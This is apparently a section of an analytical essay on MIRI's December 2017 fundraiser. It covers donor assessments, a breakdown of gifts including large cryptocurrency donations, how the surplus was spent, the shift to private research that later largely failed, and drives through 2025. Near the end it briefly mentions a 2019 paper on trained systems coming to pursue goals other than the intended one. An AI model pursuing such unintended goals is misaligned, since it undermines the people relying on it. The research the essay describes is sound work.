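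### Whether to give

MIRI told donors that its need was less urgent and that, because of its longer runway, this might be a better year than usual for long-time supporters to consider other projects. But it also said that it knew of no better use for an additional dollar, and that the result of the fundraiser would affect its growth.

The accounts support the first part of that advice. MIRI's forecast for 2019 implies that even without the fundraiser it would enter 2018 with about $4.2 million in reserve, enough for about 18 months at the 2018 budget. It had $2.4 million in the autumn of 2016. A lack of money had limited MIRI's hiring in 2016, but in 2017 it underspent because it added fewer researchers than planned. The case for giving in 2017 depended on whether MIRI could hire engineers faster than it had hired mathematicians.

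In Open Philanthropy's suggestions for individual donors at the end of 2017, Nick Beckstead, who had investigated both grants, no longer preferred MIRI to the Future of Humanity Institute, because he saw less difference in how much more money each could use. He was also more impressed than before by both organizations' records. Dewey again included MIRI among his suggestions, but referred readers to the previous year's comments and the new grant write-up. He gave his own money to a fund that Beckstead managed. MIRI's *January 2018 newsletter* (2018) listed both men among those recommending MIRI, although Open Philanthropy had warned that these suggestions were not outright recommendations.

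Ben Hoskin, who wrote on the forums as Larks, looked more closely at the research. He thought 2017 was something of a "down year" for MIRI, judging by its published papers. He had already given MIRI credit for logical induction in 2016 and would not do so again. Several of the 2017 papers mainly explained earlier ideas better, including a shorter account of logical induction and two papers on decision theory. When he asked for the year's main achievements, MIRI pointed him to posts on its research forum about how agents in a game could form stable models of each other. He found the posts interesting but unfinished, and wanted to see them written up as papers before he assessed them.

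Hoskin worried that MIRI might produce valuable work that outsiders could no longer judge, making it harder for donors to choose well and for new researchers to enter the field. MIRI had predicted in April that it would publish less, so outsiders could not tell from its publications alone whether its private work was going well. He still made a significant donation to MIRI, which he considered a long shot but almost impossible to replace. He made another to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute because he was impressed by how much it produced on about $117,000 a year.

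Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who gave $10,000, was far more confident. He considered MIRI the best place to give by a wide margin and valued its work on decision theory even more than logical induction. Part of his case rested on private information he could not share, and he hoped the size of his gift would show readers how serious he was. He also disclosed that he had several friends at MIRI, had once run a strategy meeting for them, and had met his wife through the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing.

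## What the December 2017 drive raised and what followed

The drive had passed its lowest target by 14 December and raised twice its highest target by the end of the month. MIRI (2018) reported $2,504,625 from 358 donors, more than four times what 251 donors had given to the 2016 drive. This was nearly all of the roughly $2.6 million that MIRI had seemed to need from its donors by the start of 2019.

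### Who gave

| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | $763,970 |
| 42 donors who gave $5,000 to $50,000 | $631,595 |
| Christian Calderon, a cryptocurrency enthusiast | $367,575 |
| Poker players' match | about $300,000 |
| 75 donors who gave $500 to $5,000 | $113,556 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $100,000 |
| Marius van Voorden, an early bitcoin investor | $59,251 |
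| Everyone else | about $169,000 |

Buterin, Calderon and the match together provided 57 percent of the money. But the increase did not come only from a few very large gifts, since the 42 mid-sized donors alone gave more than the whole 2016 drive had raised. The last row, which covers about 235 people, must include some bigger gifts or employers' matching money, because 235 gifts of less than $500 could not add up to $169,000.

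MIRI's later figures differ slightly. It reported 341 donors in its January newsletter, and $764,970 from Buterin and $295,899 from the match in its annual review.

The match came from the professional poker player Dan Smith and from Tom and Martin Crowley, whom the magazine Card Player described as successful daily fantasy sports players. With the charity Raising for Effective Giving, they offered to match donations to ten organisations dollar for dollar, at first up to $1 million in total and later up to $2 million. Most of the ten worked on global health, animal welfare or criminal justice, and MIRI was the only one concerned with global catastrophic risk. Donors could give through the challenge's website or, as MIRI (2017) recommended, give to MIRI directly and email the receipt. MIRI's share had a cap of $300,000, which its donors reached within two weeks.

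MIRI had stopped using matches in 2015 because most of its large donors would have given anyway. The 2017 match did increase MIRI's income, since each matched dollar brought in another until the cap. Its effect on charity as a whole was probably smaller, because donors to the ten organisations had used up the $2 million by 28 December, and much of MIRI's $300,000 would probably otherwise have gone to the other nine. The match was therefore a good reason to give to MIRI for donors who thought it much better than the others, but a weak one for those who liked all ten about equally.

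### The drive without its windfalls

Without Buterin's gift, the drive would have raised about $1.74 million, still nearly $500,000 above its top target. Cryptocurrency donations as a whole made up 66 percent of the total. Without them, the drive would have raised about $850,000, which was its middle target.

That second sum is approximate. In its annual review, MIRI (2018) reported 2017 income of $5,849,500, of which about 42 percent, or $2.46 million, was cryptocurrency. An anonymous investor had given $1.01 million of this in May, so at most $1.45 million in cryptocurrency came in December. On those figures, donors gave at least $1.05 million to the drive in other forms. The two percentages don't match, but either one puts the drive's total between roughly its middle target and its top one.

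Neither subtraction shows what donors would have given without the windfalls. Buterin gave near the very end of the drive, when few people had time to change their plans in response, so the first sum is probably not far off. The second is much less reliable. American donors who give away an asset that has risen in value avoid the tax they would owe if they sold it, so some people who gave bitcoin might otherwise have given dollars. The second subtraction also removes the match, which the three players paid in bitcoin, but keeps any dollar gifts that the match may have prompted. A shortfall in late December might also have attracted people who gave nothing to the successful drive, as the 2016 shortfall did.

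The figures for the whole year are a better guide to ordinary support. Excluding cryptocurrency, MIRI raised about $3.4 million in 2017, 50 percent more than its 2016 total. The larger Open Philanthropy grant accounts for $750,000 of the increase. Without the grants, the amount raised grew by a fifth, from about $1.8 million to $2.15 million. The number of contributors rose by 38 percent to 745. This growth was healthy, but far too small to explain why total income reached two and a half times its 2016 level.

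### More money than hires

In November 2018, MIRI (2018) expected to spend around $3.5 million that year, against a forecast of $2.8 million. It had a net gain of two research staff, and wanted about ten by the end of 2019. Its final spending for 2018 was just over $3.75 million (MIRI, *2018 in Review*, 2019), more than the $3.5 million it had planned for 2019.

MIRI spent much of the extra money on recruitment. It ran eight all-expenses-paid workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, where programmers learned about the problem and staff got to know possible recruits. It spent about $170,000 on nine interns, who stayed for two and a half months on average. It could also offer engineers wages closer to what they would earn elsewhere, and it raised the pay of some existing staff who had previously asked for low salaries to keep costs down. MIRI also spent about $300,000 of it on a new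 office in Berkeley. It began paying for the office two months before it could move in, and had to renovate it because the layout was too open for researchers who needed quiet.

MIRI was pleased with these results and took 2018 as evidence that it could turn unexpected money into valuable work. The hiring figures support that only in part. By November, the workshops had produced one full-time researcher and about ten people with good prospects of joining in 2019. Some of those people did join, since most of the net growth in staff came in 2019 and MIRI's recruits and trial staff typically came through the workshops. Other participants went to other AI safety organisations, which MIRI also counted as a success.

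In its December 2019 appeal, MIRI (2019) said that its research staff had grown by eight in two years. The research team had 19 people at the end of 2019, including one on a six-month trial, and a twentieth was due in February. Total staff was about 30. MIRI had come fairly close to its goal of adding ten research staff, but it spent around $6 million in 2019, some 70 percent more than it had forecast two years earlier.

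The top target was meant to let MIRI hire about twice as fast as planned. Donors gave twice that amount, but MIRI still hired a little more slowly than planned, so a lack of money was evidently not the obstacle. The last $1.25 million of the drive paid for better salaries, a better office and a wider search for recruits, but added few if any researchers beyond those in the original plan.

### Public results and private research

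MIRI continued to rate its published research on its five-point scale. Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, made the forecasts for 2018.

| Area | 2017: forecast / rating | 2018: forecast / rating |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| World-models (how an agent can model a world it is part of) | 2 / 2 | 3 / 1 |
| Robust delegation (how to hand a task safely to another agent) | 1 / 4 | 2 / 1 |
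| Subsystem alignment (how to keep parts of a system from pursuing goals of their own) | none | 2 / 2 |

The 2017 rating of 4 was for progress on how an agent can trust a successor that reasons much as it does, and for a clearer account of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once someone aims at it. In 2018, no area beat its forecast. MIRI said that it had kept more of the year's research private than Garrabrant expected, and that the ratings were not meant to describe its overall progress. The ratings therefore give little information about the work that the new money was mainly meant to fund.

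In November 2018, Soares (2018) announced that MIRI's policy was to keep most results internal unless the staff specifically decided to release them. He described the new research only in outline. Modern AI systems learn mostly by gradient descent, which adjusts a vast number of settings a little at a time until the system performs better. Nobody designs the way such a system reasons, so it is hard to tell what it is optimizing for. MIRI wanted a different foundation for AI, one as widely useful as gradient descent but that people could understand from the start, and it was writing software to test its ideas.

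Soares explained the policy by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible error in a calculation, makes results more trustworthy without making computers faster. He said that if MIRI's theory turned out to be like that, MIRI should share it as widely as possible. But probability theory helped people invent machine learning, and he said it was very hard to know in advance which kind of theory one was working on. Researchers also reported thinking more freely in sessions where everyone had agreed to share nothing.

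Soares admitted that the policy would make it harder to recruit people, get outside criticism and raise money, which was why MIRI had not adopted it years earlier. One change since then was that money seemed less scarce. The donors of 2017 had thus helped make possible a policy that would make MIRI much harder for later donors to judge. Even MIRI had little evidence of its own progress, since Soares wrote that the signs of it were mostly abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations.

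A year later he was disappointed by how long the work was taking. He still felt less confused every week and expected results on the central problems reasonably soon, but they did not come. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about "has, at this point, largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the reason for stopping was that he thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline and this approach was too slow to meet it. Some staff left, some moved to other projects and some tried to rescue the research.

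Outsiders cannot choose between his three explanations, because they have not seen the work. Ben Hoskin had a similar worry in 2017, though he feared that MIRI would do valuable research that nobody could assess. MIRI had told donors that most experiments don't work, and Open Philanthropy had justified its grant by a small chance of a very large benefit, so the failure doesn't prove that the donors made a bad bet. It does suggest that a researcher's sense of becoming less confused is a poor guide to when results will arrive.

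The verdict also did not cover all of MIRI's work in those years. Its public work included *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how a system trained for one goal may come to pursue another. Evan Hubinger worked on it as a MIRI intern and then joined the staff, and MIRI was extremely happy with the discussion and research that followed. Since the surplus had helped pay for a larger internship programme, some of it may have done more good through public research than through the private projects.

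Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, repeated Soares's verdict in the 2024 strategy update. MIRI had spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and supporting the older research on a smaller scale. In 2023 it turned mainly to policy and public communication, seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and had found politicians and the public more willing to listen than it expected. Five years earlier, Soares had said that MIRI should leave outreach to others because its advantage lay in research.

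### The donors after 2017

Cryptocurrency prices fell in 2018, and the next drive raised much less. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) gives a total of $951,817 from 348 donors, almost as many people as in 2017. About 6 percent of the money came from holders of cryptocurrency. Excluding cryptocurrency and each year's match, the total fell from about $850,000 in 2017 to $670,000 in 2018. A new match organised by Dan Smith added $229,000 in 2018, which brings that year's total without cryptocurrency to roughly $895,000.

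Income for all of 2018 held up better, at $5.1 million. A second anonymous Ethereum investor, this one in Canada, gave $1.02 million. MIRI (2018) announced that summer that Nick Beckstead had recommended a $489,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from individuals.

The December 2019 drive had a target of $1 million and raised $601,120, almost the same as the 2016 drive, although MIRI's budget had more than tripled since then. In *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020), MIRI staff listed several possible reasons for the shortfall without claiming to know how much each one mattered. Some donors were waiting for the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, to recover. Several disliked MIRI's secrecy or felt unable to judge its work because of it, as Soares had predicted. Each year's total also depended heavily on one to four large donors, and in 2019 nobody gave more than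 $100,000. MIRI had also been advising supporters to give sooner, which may have moved some gifts from 2019 to 2017 and 2018.

MIRI then held no drive for six years. In 2020 it received a grant of about $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy. In 2021 the anonymous investor who had donated in May 2017 gave again, this time in MKR, another cryptocurrency, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. The donor let MIRI spend up to $2.5 million of this each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million in 2025. Buterin also unexpectedly gave ether worth $4,378,159.

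These two people had given about $1.8 million in 2017 and now gave about $20 million, within months of MIRI's announcement that its main research had largely failed. Cryptocurrency was booming again, and the timing of their gifts follows its price much more closely than it follows MIRI's results. Gaining these two supporters may have been the most valuable thing that happened for MIRI's finances in 2017.

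By the end of 2025, MIRI was spending about $7.1 million a year, mostly on warning the public and advising governments. MIRI (2025) set a target of $6 million for a new December drive. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, would match the first $1.6 million that other donors gave, dollar for dollar. More than 70 percent of the money arrived in the last week of the year. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1,802,437, and the match brought the total to $3.4 million.

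MIRI called the 2025 drive its largest fundraiser ever, which is true only when counting matching funds. Without them, the 2017 drive raised about $2.2 million and the 2025 drive $1.8 million, and adjusting for inflation would widen the gap. But the 2025 drive took place while cryptocurrency prices were falling, and 195 of its donors were new.

The drive still fell $2.6 million short of its target. In January 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to make up the difference. Soon after, MIRI received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune also funds Good Ventures, the foundation that helped create Open Philanthropy. The drive and the two gifts together roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.
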